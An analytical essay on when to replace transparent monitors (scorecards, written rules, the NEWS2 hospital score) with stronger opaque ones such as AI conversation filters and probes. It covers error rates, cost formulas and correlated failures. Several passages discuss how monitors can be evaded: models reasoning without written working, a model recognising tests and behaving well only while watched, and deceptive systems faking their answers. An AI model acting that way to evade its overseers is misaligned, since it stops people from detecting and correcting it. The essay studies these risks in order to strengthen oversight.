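# Replacing transparent monitors with stronger opaque ones: when to do it and on what evidence

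## What monitors do, and the steps by which one replaces another

A monitor examines another system's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring AI systems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists two responses to an alarm, setting off an automatic safeguard or bringing in a human reviewer. Some monitors are transparent, meaning that a competent person can read the whole decision rule, check it and work through a case by hand. Others are opaque because the rule is too complex for that or its owner keeps it secret.

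Opaque monitors are often better at the job. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that more accurate families of machine-learning models are generally harder to understand, though simple models do well on simple problems. So a hospital, bank or AI company with a working transparent monitor may be able to replace it with a stronger one that nobody can fully inspect. It then has to decide whether to switch, what evidence would justify switching, and whether to keep the old monitor running afterwards.

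### Three monitors

A filter on an AI model's conversations is one kind of monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the filter Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores the exchange between user and model while the model is answering. Similar filters are widespread in chat applications, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

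Lenders use credit scores to monitor borrowers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in *What is a credit score?*, describes a score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. The inputs come from the person's credit report and include past payments, current debt, the number and age of accounts, and recent applications for credit. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk, so a score below the lender's cut-off serves as the alarm. Many lenders compute the score with a scorecard. *About Credit Scorecards*, documentation from the software company MathWorks, explains that each characteristic, such as time in the current job, earns points, and the total is the score.

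Hospitals in Britain use a scorecard too. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) turns six routine measurements into points: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. A patient on extra oxygen gets two more points. Under the thresholds in the College's *Chart 2* (2017), a patient who scores 4 or less stays with the ward team, a score of 5 or 6 requires an urgent response, and a score of 7 or more requires a team with critical care skills.

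### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. It misses 20% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of bad cases for which the monitor raises no alarm, here 20 out of 100. Medical papers usually report the share caught, here 80%, and call it "sensitivity". The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The other 98% is the "specificity". Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are justified, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. About seven in ten alarms are false, even though the monitor correctly passes 98% of harmless cases, because there are 99 harmless cases for every bad one.

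Because positive predictive value depends on how rare bad cases are, it is a poor basis for comparing monitors tested in different settings. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested SHIELD, a filter for chatbots that people use for company, on 498 conversations. SHIELD missed 41% of the bad conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, so it was worse than the monitor in the table on both measures. Yet 63% of its alarms were justified, because 12.9% of the test conversations were bad. If only 1% had been bad, the same error rates would have made about one alarm in ten justified.

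Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the extra detections may not justify them. The original hospital score treated an extreme value on any single measurement as equivalent to a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians dropped that equivalence after an analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care on single extreme values would increase the workload by 40% and the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%.

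AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that outputs only yes or no has one threshold, and if ties count as half, its AUROC is (1 + share caught − false-alarm rate) / 2. For the monitor in the table, that is (1 + 0.80 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.89. AUROC's weakness is that it includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless traffic.

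Other single-number summaries have a similar problem. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their filter for logged AI conversations with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same job. On user requests, the two had nearly equal F1 scores, which combine the share of bad cases caught with the positive predictive value, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. The team explains that the reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the limit loses many true detections. The developers used their own benchmark, which calls for some caution about the size of the gap.

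A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change from one set of prompts to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of one pool of harmless prompts, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool. If the false-alarm rate in the table only doubled on new traffic, the monitor would raise 396 false alarms and its positive predictive value would fall from 29% to 17%. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

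### What "transparent" can mean

People use "transparent" to mean different things. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) separates three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and calculate its output for a given input. It is decomposable if a person can examine each part, such as one input and its weight, on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A transparent monitor needs to be simulatable, and many monitors are not simulatable even though their formulas are open to scrutiny.

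The easiest case is a written rule, such as "hold any payment above £10,000 to a new account". An auditor can work out exactly when it applies and will soon notice that two payments of £6,000 would not trigger it, but needs records to find out how often fraudsters split payments this way. US bank regulators treat such rules lightly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a "model", provided they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

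A credit scorecard with statistically derived points would presumably still count as a model, even though anyone can add it up. An auditor can recompute any total and see which item pushed it over the threshold, which makes faults easier to repair. For example, users of the hospital score reported that it could encourage staff to give too much oxygen to some patients with chronic lung disease, for whom a saturation of 88–92% is the right target and more oxygen can be dangerous. The Royal College of Physicians added a separate oxygen scale with adjusted points for those patients. But an auditor can't tell from the card alone whether the points are right. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that when inputs move together, a weight no longer reliably measures what its input contributes. The auditor also has to be able to see the scorecard, and the Federal Reserve warns that banks may not receive the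 code, data or method behind a product they buy.

A probe looks like a scorecard on paper. It is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues give the basic form as

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at one point in the conversation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A scorecard is a weighted sum as well. The difference lies in the inputs. One line of the hospital score is the pulse, while one entry of ψ is a number with no name, among what are usually thousands. An auditor can rerun the calculation and confirm that the weights in service are the ones that passed the tests, but cannot tell from those weights which conversations the probe will miss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*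 (2016) made the general point early: linear models lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered.

An auditor cannot check that written reasoning produced a decision, even though such reasoning looks the most open of all. Developers now typically have one AI model watch another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls a system that reads this text a chain-of-thought monitor. A language-model monitor may also write out reasons for its own verdict. In both cases, an auditor can check only whether the text is consistent with the action or verdict that followed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that the chain of thought does not represent a model's full computation.

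The part of a model's reasoning that it does not write down appears to be growing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Explanations that a separate method produces after a decision may also fail to reflect the real reasons for it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for models that people can interpret in the first place.

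Monitors that need less computation or have fewer parameters are not necessarily more transparent. Iris Content Guard needs between a half and a fourteenth of the computation of its rivals and runs on a single graphics processor, but it has 28.7 billion parameters and returns 14 scores without explanation. A probe needs almost no computation and is no easier to interpret. Prompted models need more computation, but they follow a written policy and can give reasons, though those reasons may be unreliable.

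An auditor who can't understand a monitor by reading it has to test it from outside. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model and that they would detect a model running out of control. Evaluators can examine both claims without understanding the weights. The Federal Reserve likewise accepts comparison with other models when studying the theory behind a model is impractical.

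### Six steps from the old monitor to the new

Outside testing takes time, and an organisation can give the new monitor authority only as the evidence comes in. The full changeover has six steps, though organisations often skip some: comparison on past records, a silent run, advice to a human, shared authority, primary authority with the old monitor as fallback, and retirement of the old monitor.

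In a comparison on past records, both monitors score old cases with known outcomes. This does not change how anyone is treated, and undoing the step only requires discarding the results. The new danger is that people will trust those results too much. Next year's cases may differ from the old ones, and the old monitor affected which outcomes are known. For example, a lender that turned an applicant down never learned whether that person would have repaid.

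A silent run puts the new monitor on live cases while nobody acts on its scores. Anthropic did this with its conversation filter, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of traffic, whereas an earlier version had refused 0.38%. The flag rate is good evidence of how many alarms staff would have to handle but reveals little about misses, because a monitor that overlooked everything would also have a low rate. A silent run exposes live personal data to one more system, and some of the alarms nobody acts on may be true. Switching the new monitor off completely restores the earlier state.

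When the new monitor starts advising a human, its output begins to affect people, because a doctor or reviewer sees it before deciding. A false alarm can mislead that person, and a missed case can falsely reassure them. At the rates in the table, they would spend time on 198 harmless cases for every 80 bad ones. Removing the score from the screen is quick, but staff who relied on it may have stopped looking for the signs themselves, and that habit takes longer to reverse.

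Shared authority lets the new monitor trigger action without a person's agreement, while the old one keeps some of its power. The harm this can do depends on how the two are combined. If either monitor can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up, and two monitors with the false-alarm rate in the table could flag up to 396 harmless cases between them. In a cascade, one monitor screens every case and passes only the suspicious ones to the other, so the second cannot catch any of the 20 bad cases that the first missed. An engineer can quickly return sole authority to the old monitor, but that does not undo the decisions already taken. Some of these are easy to put right, as when a user resends a blocked message, but a family refused a mortgage may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

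Once the new monitor has primary authority, when it raises no alarm, normally no one looks at the case further. An old monitor kept as a fallback will catch some of what the new one misses if it still checks every case and can raise an alarm, but none of it if it only runs when the new one breaks down. Breakdowns do happen, and even in the small SHIELD test one case went missing because a software connection failed. Going back is easy only while the old monitor still works, its inputs are still collected, its thresholds are up to date and its users are in practice. If the organisation has switched under pressure, before finishing its checks, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the new model's use or monitoring its performance more closely.

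Retiring the old monitor means switching it off for good. The organisation loses its protection against breakdowns and a source of comparison, so it may not notice if the new monitor slowly gets worse. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. It recommends that developers preserve the oversight channels they have and develop newer techniques as fallbacks.

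Bringing back a retired monitor can mean building it again. The hospital score is a sheet of paper that anyone can download, but its origins go back to 2005, it came out in 2012, and by 2017 more than 120,000 NHS staff had completed the online training. Bryan Williams, who chaired the group behind it, wrote in the Royal College of Physicians report that developing the score was "relatively straightforward" compared with getting the health service to change. A hospital that gave up the score could keep the chart on file, but to use it again, the hospital would have to retrain its staff and restore the routine of measurements and the common language the score gives wards and ambulance crews.

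## Arguments for keeping, replacing or combining monitors

Rebuilding a retired monitor is expensive, which is a reason to hesitate before replacing it. Hesitation costs something too, because the old monitor goes on missing cases that a stronger one would catch. An organisation can compare the two by estimating what each monitor costs per case:

expected cost = p·m·M + (1 − p)·f·A + H

Here p is the prevalence (the share of cases that are bad), m is the miss rate, M is the loss from one miss, f is the false-alarm rate, and A is the loss from one false alarm. H is the expected loss from faults that testing does not reveal, such as poor performance on a group of patients absent from the test data, or on a trick that no tester thought of. Tests supply m and f, and the organisation has to choose values for M and A. H is harder to estimate, because anything the tests had measured would already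 be in m or f.

The monitor in the earlier table misses 20 of 100 bad cases and raises 198 false alarms in 10,000 cases. If a miss costs £10,000 and a false alarm costs £50 in reviewer time, its measured cost is £200,000 + £9,900 = £209,900. An opaque monitor that misses only 10 bad cases and raises the same number of false alarms would have a measured cost of £109,900. Switching would therefore save money unless the opaque monitor's hidden faults cost at least £100,000 more than the old monitor's.

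Suppose a software update stops the new monitor from raising any alarms and nobody notices, so it misses all 100 bad cases in every 10,000. If the fault lasts for a fraction q of the year, the monitor averages 10 + 90q misses per 10,000 cases over the year. That equals the old monitor's 20 when q is one-ninth, or about 40 days. A smaller gain in accuracy would be cancelled sooner. If the new monitor normally missed 19 cases instead of 10, the same fault would cancel the benefit in four or five days.

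People who want to keep transparent monitors argue that the gap in m is usually small and that opaque monitors have a large H. Their opponents think that good trials can reduce H, and that a higher m leads to more deaths. Others doubt that anyone can estimate H well, and would rather run both monitors so that a fault in one does less damage.

### Keeping the monitor that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, directs much of her case against the popular compromise of using an opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. She argues that if the explanation matched the opaque model completely, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the opaque model. An explanation that matches less often, say in 90% of cases, is wrong in the rest, and the user does not know which cases those are.

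Two models can reach the same answers from different inputs, so even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that they use the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be connected to race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. An auditor who trusted the simple model could therefore look for the fault in the wrong place.

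*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still make a clinician and an AI system more accurate together. That may be true of a monitor's alarms, where a reviewer has an explanation to weigh. Explanations help less with the cases a monitor misses, because usually nobody reviews them.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires opacity. For tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team lowered the error rate more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Rudin chose to work in these fields, though,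 so her results don't show how often the accuracy gap is small elsewhere.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Either rule needs an agreed way of measuring "equally well", and Mayo (2022) points out in *The AI/ML Wars* that Rudin doesn't specify one. A readable model with the same AUROC might still miss more cases at the threshold the organisation uses.

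Rudin notes that COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, and that typing errors are common. Rudin gives a list of three if-then rules, based on age, past offences and sex, that has similar error rates to COMPAS on data from one Florida county. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A readable scorecard with 130 entries would have the same problem, so this argument supports using models with few inputs more than it supports using readable ones.

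Secrecy also complicates Rudin's examples. Mayo observes that many of the failures Rudin lists involve proprietary models, and Rudin writes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. An organisation using such a model could demand disclosure rather than replace it, but disclosure would not make a model with millions of weights interpretable.

### Why a simple model often exists

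Rudin explains the small gap using what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error on a given dataset is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film that gives four views of one murder.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees, logistic regression and a readable additive model predicted defaults about equally well but relied on different information. The team measured this by scrambling one input at a time and recording how much each model's loss rose. Of three inputs, the most important for the boosted trees was an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, which raised the model's loss by 18% when scrambled. For logistic regression it was the share of available credit the borrower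 was using (23%), and for the additive model it was the number of recent credit enquiries (8%).

The argument that a simple model is probably among the good ones starts with noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one of them loses a job, and no model can predict that from the records. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace what follows:

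1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. A flexible model therefore learns accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst sees this in testing and restricts the search to simpler models.
4. Among those simpler models, a larger fraction comes close to the best.

The third step already produces a simpler model, and a geometrical argument suggests that the analyst can often simplify further. Each model is represented as a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the models differ. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then every ball of radius δ centred on a complex model contains a simple model. So if N such balls fit without overlapping inside the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best complex one, then that set contains at least N simple models.

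This argument assumes that there is always a simple model about as accurate as the opaque one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) claims its result only under "suitable assumptions". The assumption is plausible for tabular data, where a single decision tree about five levels deep can often match a boosted model. But a good simple model may exist without anyone having found it. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a standard method for building trees since 1984, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, the set of models about as accurate as the best one. A newer algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree that was about as accurate on the FICO data as the best opaque models.

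When an organisation compares its ten-year-old scorecard with a new opaque model, any difference in performance may come from the scorecard's age rather than its transparency. A fair test also includes the best readable model that current methods can build from the same data. If that model closes most of the gap, the organisation avoids most of the extra misses without having to guess at the hidden faults of a model it cannot read.

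### Text, images and the logs of AI agents

None of this transfers easily to a filter on AI conversations. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) grants that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, whereas a borrower with a given record may or may not repay. The chain of steps above begins with noise, so it does not apply where there is none. Rudin and colleagues add that when a complicated function determines every outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

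The logs of AI agents record what a model did while carrying out a task. Some questions about them have definite answers, such as whether the agent opened a password file. Others, such as whether it was trying to sabotage the work, are often debatable, so human labels will disagree and the data will be noisy. Noise alone isn't enough for the argument to hold, because the geometrical step still needs a simple model close to each complex one. There is little reason to expect a short formula over raw words to come close to a language model's output on a long log.

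Engineers can create readable columns by counting deleted files, attempts to use credentials or changes to security settings. A scorecard built on those columns would be transparent and could work well against familiar misbehaviour, but it would cover only behaviour that someone had thought to count. The theory also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a user or an AI model is trying to evade the monitor.

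That problem also affects Rudin's reply to the worry that people will game a published rule. She argues that a well-designed measure turns gaming into improvement, as when borrowers raise their credit scores by becoming more creditworthy. This is true of a borrower who pays off debts, but not of a fraudster who splits one payment into two to stay under a limit, which improves the score without changing the fraud. This is a reason to keep a monitor secret when it faces opponents, and it mostly doesn't apply to credit scores.

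Rudin has tried to extend readability to images. Her collaborators built neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A user can see which comparisons produced the answer, but nobody could work through the calculation of each similarity by hand, so a monitor of this type would still be opaque in the sense used here. The policy of Rudin and colleagues would still permit an opaque model where there is no practical way to build a readable one, which is a fair description of most filters on free text.

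### Replacing on proven performance

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the opposing case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because experience and trials show they help. *"Just" accuracy?*, which argues against London's conclusion, agrees that such uncertainty pervades medicine and that doctors cannot always say why a treatment works.

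London also thinks that explanations can do harm. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, on the theory that this would prevent the disease from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Readers could likewise trust a scorecard because its items make sense, even if the points assigned to them are wrong.

London emphasizes the first term of the formula most. A less accurate diagnostic system leaves diseases undetected, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring patients some other benefit. In the worked example, keeping the old monitor means 10 more misses in every 10,000 cases. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard have since defended interpretability in medicine against this charge.

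Some critics of explanation also side with London. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations for opaque models. But in a passage that Mayo quotes, they recommend "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many different populations as possible. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors trust because many randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective, even though scientists disagree about how it works. They still see a use for explanations, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, reporting on a talk by Ghassemi, describes as auditing systems for flaws and biases.

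London argues that regulators should limit each system to the specific task for which it has been validated. Developers should also look for the circumstances in which it fails, test it against standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it in use. An organisation that replaced its monitor solely because the new one scored well on past records would not meet these conditions.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The prediction matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could do without intensive care might have sent home asthmatic patients who needed it. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could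 read and adjust. London answers that the network was right about deaths under existing care, which is what it had learned to predict, and that nobody should use it for a different decision without testing it on that decision.

He is right about that, but the case also supports Rudin. The network would have passed a comparison on past records, since asthmatic patients in those records did survive. A live trial could have exposed the fault, but it might have harmed some patients. A doctor reading a model that subtracted points for asthma might have questioned it in minutes. Experiments are needed to measure how often readers catch such errors.

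### What a trial leaves out

Rudin would probably answer London that a trial measures how often a system goes wrong but doesn't show which cases will go wrong next. Her slides for a talk at the Philadelphia Fed list what the user of an opaque model has to assume, including that someone entered the information correctly, that the dataset is trustworthy, and that the reported accuracy applies to the people in question. A trial can support all of these for the hospital and the months in which it ran, but next year's patients, or another hospital's, may be different.

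The comparison with drugs is weakest on whether trial results apply to new settings and new versions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that drug-trial results are supposed to carry over to ordinary practice, while a machine-learning model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the data differ. Developers also retrain their models, while a drug such as paracetamol remains the same molecule. Rudin and colleagues cite work in which changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start training, could dramatically change the finished model's behavior. A trial of one version may therefore give limited assurance about the next.

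Transparent monitors also drift, and a hospital score calibrated on one population can fail on another, but users can often see why. Users of the early warning score could trace its oxygen problem to one line of the card, whereas with an opaque monitor they would have had to find the pattern in the outcomes.

Some objections do not concern expected cost. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources, which could apply even if every allocation were accurate. An organisation that accepts this has to treat explainability as a limit on its choices, since no value of M or A captures it. The argument is strongest where an alarm deprives a person of something, such as a loan or a place in intensive care, and weak where the monitor watches software.

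### Looking inside the opaque monitor

Researchers might not have to choose between transparency and strength if they could learn to interpret the opaque monitor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that looking inside AI models might let researchers systematically block all "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. People now discover jailbreaks only by trying them. Some go further and argue that only internal evidence can expose a deceptive AI system, because such a system could easily fake its answers but less easily fake its internal processing.

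Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in 2025 that he no longer believed this research offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Networks spread a single concept over many neurons, and the tools for separating concepts make errors and miss things. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network computes, so they cannot check their interpretations against one. Above all, they would have to show that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding such a mechanism would be informative, but failing to find one might only mean that they had looked in the wrong place. Nanda asks whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

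He does not think testing from outside does any better, because a model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. He claims that, on current lines of research, neither approach will give high reliability (tentatively, something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) against systems much more capable than people. He says he is unsure of this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers could change what is possible.

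Nanda's argument is about neural networks, so it doesn't weaken the case for a six-line scorecard. It counts against adopting an opaque monitor now and relying on interpretability research to bring H close to zero later. It is also a problem for London's side, because it suggests that testing won't bring H close to zero either when the system can tell that it is being tested.

### Running both

Nanda recommends using several imperfect defences together. A probe that needs little compute could screen everything, and whatever it flags could go to a check that needs more compute, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought. He thinks even a method that is no more accurate than the others adds value if its errors are not correlated with theirs.

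The same reasoning applies to an old transparent monitor beside a new opaque one. A written rule misses whatever its authors did not foresee, but it fires whenever its condition holds, however the case is worded. A language-model monitor can recognise a threat that nobody listed, but a cleverly worded input may still mislead it. Rashomon sets give some further support for using both, because models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about individual cases, so one may catch what the other misses. Noise reduces the benefit of using both, because when a bad outcome depends on something absent from the data, every monitor that uses those data will miss it.

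Costs for the worked example, given per 10,000 cases, show the benefit of a parallel alarm, in which either monitor can raise the alarm. For the parallel alarm in normal operation, the figures assume the worst case, in which the old monitor catches nothing that the new one misses and the two never raise the same false alarm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor alone | 20 | 198 | £209,900 |
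| New monitor alone, working | 10 | 198 | £109,900 |
| New monitor alone, raising no alarms | 100 | 0 | £1,000,000 |
| Both, new one working | 10 | 396 | £119,800 |
| Both, new one raising no alarms | 20 | 198 | £209,900 |

Keeping the old monitor costs at most £9,900 in extra false alarms, slightly less than a single miss. If the new monitor then fails completely, the organisation loses no more than it would by going back to the old one. Keeping the old monitor is therefore worthwhile even without a good estimate of H, and any case that only the old monitor catches adds to the benefit. The result depends heavily on A, the cost of each false alarm. If A were £1,000, as it might be when a bank wrongly freezes a firm's account, the 198 extra false alarms would cost £198,000, nearly twice what the new monitor saves in misses.

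A second monitor can also reveal that the first has failed. During the 2018 California wildfires, BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google displayed, rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Several other models showed that the air was dangerous. Rudin cites this as a warning about secret models, and notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free air-quality index would have been reliable. Outsiders could not inspect BreezoMeter's model, but comparing it with another source exposed the error.

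Two monitors are harder to manage than one. Rudin warns that adding an explanation model to an opaque model leaves staff with two models to troubleshoot, and the same is true of adding a scorecard. She also describes judges who have to combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, which she suspects many of them don't know COMPAS leaves out. A nurse who sees a high early warning score beside a low opaque one similarly cannot tell whether the opaque monitor has already taken the patient's pulse into account. If the hospital lets the opaque score overrule the early warning score, staff will miss any deterioration that only the early warning score detects. If a high score on either monitor is enough to call for help, as in the table, the nurse can act without resolving the disagreement, but there will be more false alarms.

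## Mathematical results on running a simple monitor beside a complex one

How much a second monitor adds depends on how often the two monitors miss the same cases. If each misses 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, 1% of bad cases get past both. In practice, some cases are hard for every monitor, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely, and the share that gets past both tends to be above 1%.

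Suppose that 90% of bad cases are easy and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because users have disguised what they are asking for, and each monitor misses 55% of those. Overall, each monitor misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% of bad cases. If misses are independent within each group, the share that both monitors miss is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.00225 + 0.03025 = 0.0325

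or 3.25%, more than three times the 1% from multiplication. A miss by the first monitor is a sign that the case is hard, and the second monitor misses 32.5% of the cases that the first one missed.

The general rule is

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each monitor misses a particular case. The covariance is the average of θ₁·θ₂ over all bad cases, minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when the cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other, and in the example it is 2.25 percentage points. It can also be negative. If each monitor had its own 10% of hard cases and the two groups did not overlap, both would miss only 0.75% of bad cases, which is better than independence.

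In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived an early version of this rule for computer programs. They imagined a large population of programmers working from the same specification, and let θ(x) be the share whose programs fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random then fail together with probability p² + Var(θ), where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs written independently can still fail together more often than p². Littlewood and Miller later replaced the variance with a covariance to cover programs written by different methods.

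### Programs and AI models that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it. In 1984 they ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs.

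Some of the students had made the same mistake in checking whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle between the points, which should be 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot one of the two values. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare, as they do in the most critical systems.

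AI models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions and found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. These figures may not apply to monitors, because multiple-choice questions have tempting wrong answers that a monitor's yes-or-no decision lacks. But *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) studied AI monitors and found that competent ones agreed much more than weak ones did, and that combining them helped less as they improved.

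Shared misses are also hard to count. Suppose an organisation runs the two monitors from the example on 10,000 bad cases and investigates every alarm. Both monitors catch the same 8,325 cases, and each catches another 675 that the other misses. An analyst who assumed the monitors' misses were independent would estimate that both missed 675 × 675 / 8,325, or about 55 cases. The true number is 325. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that methods that estimate error rates from agreement between models have this problem, because two models that are consistently wrong in the same way do not contradict each other.

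### A channel simple enough to have no faults

Engineers rarely know the covariance in advance, so they struggle to predict how reliable a pair of systems will be. They had this problem at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England. It came online in 1995 and will run until 2055 under terms reported in World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026).

Two systems monitor the Sizewell B reactor, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the UK Parliament, the designers meant the primary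 system to protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". A minister explained in Hansard's *Sizewell B* that the nuclear inspectorate still required an acceptable safety case for the primary system's software before it would let the operator use the system.

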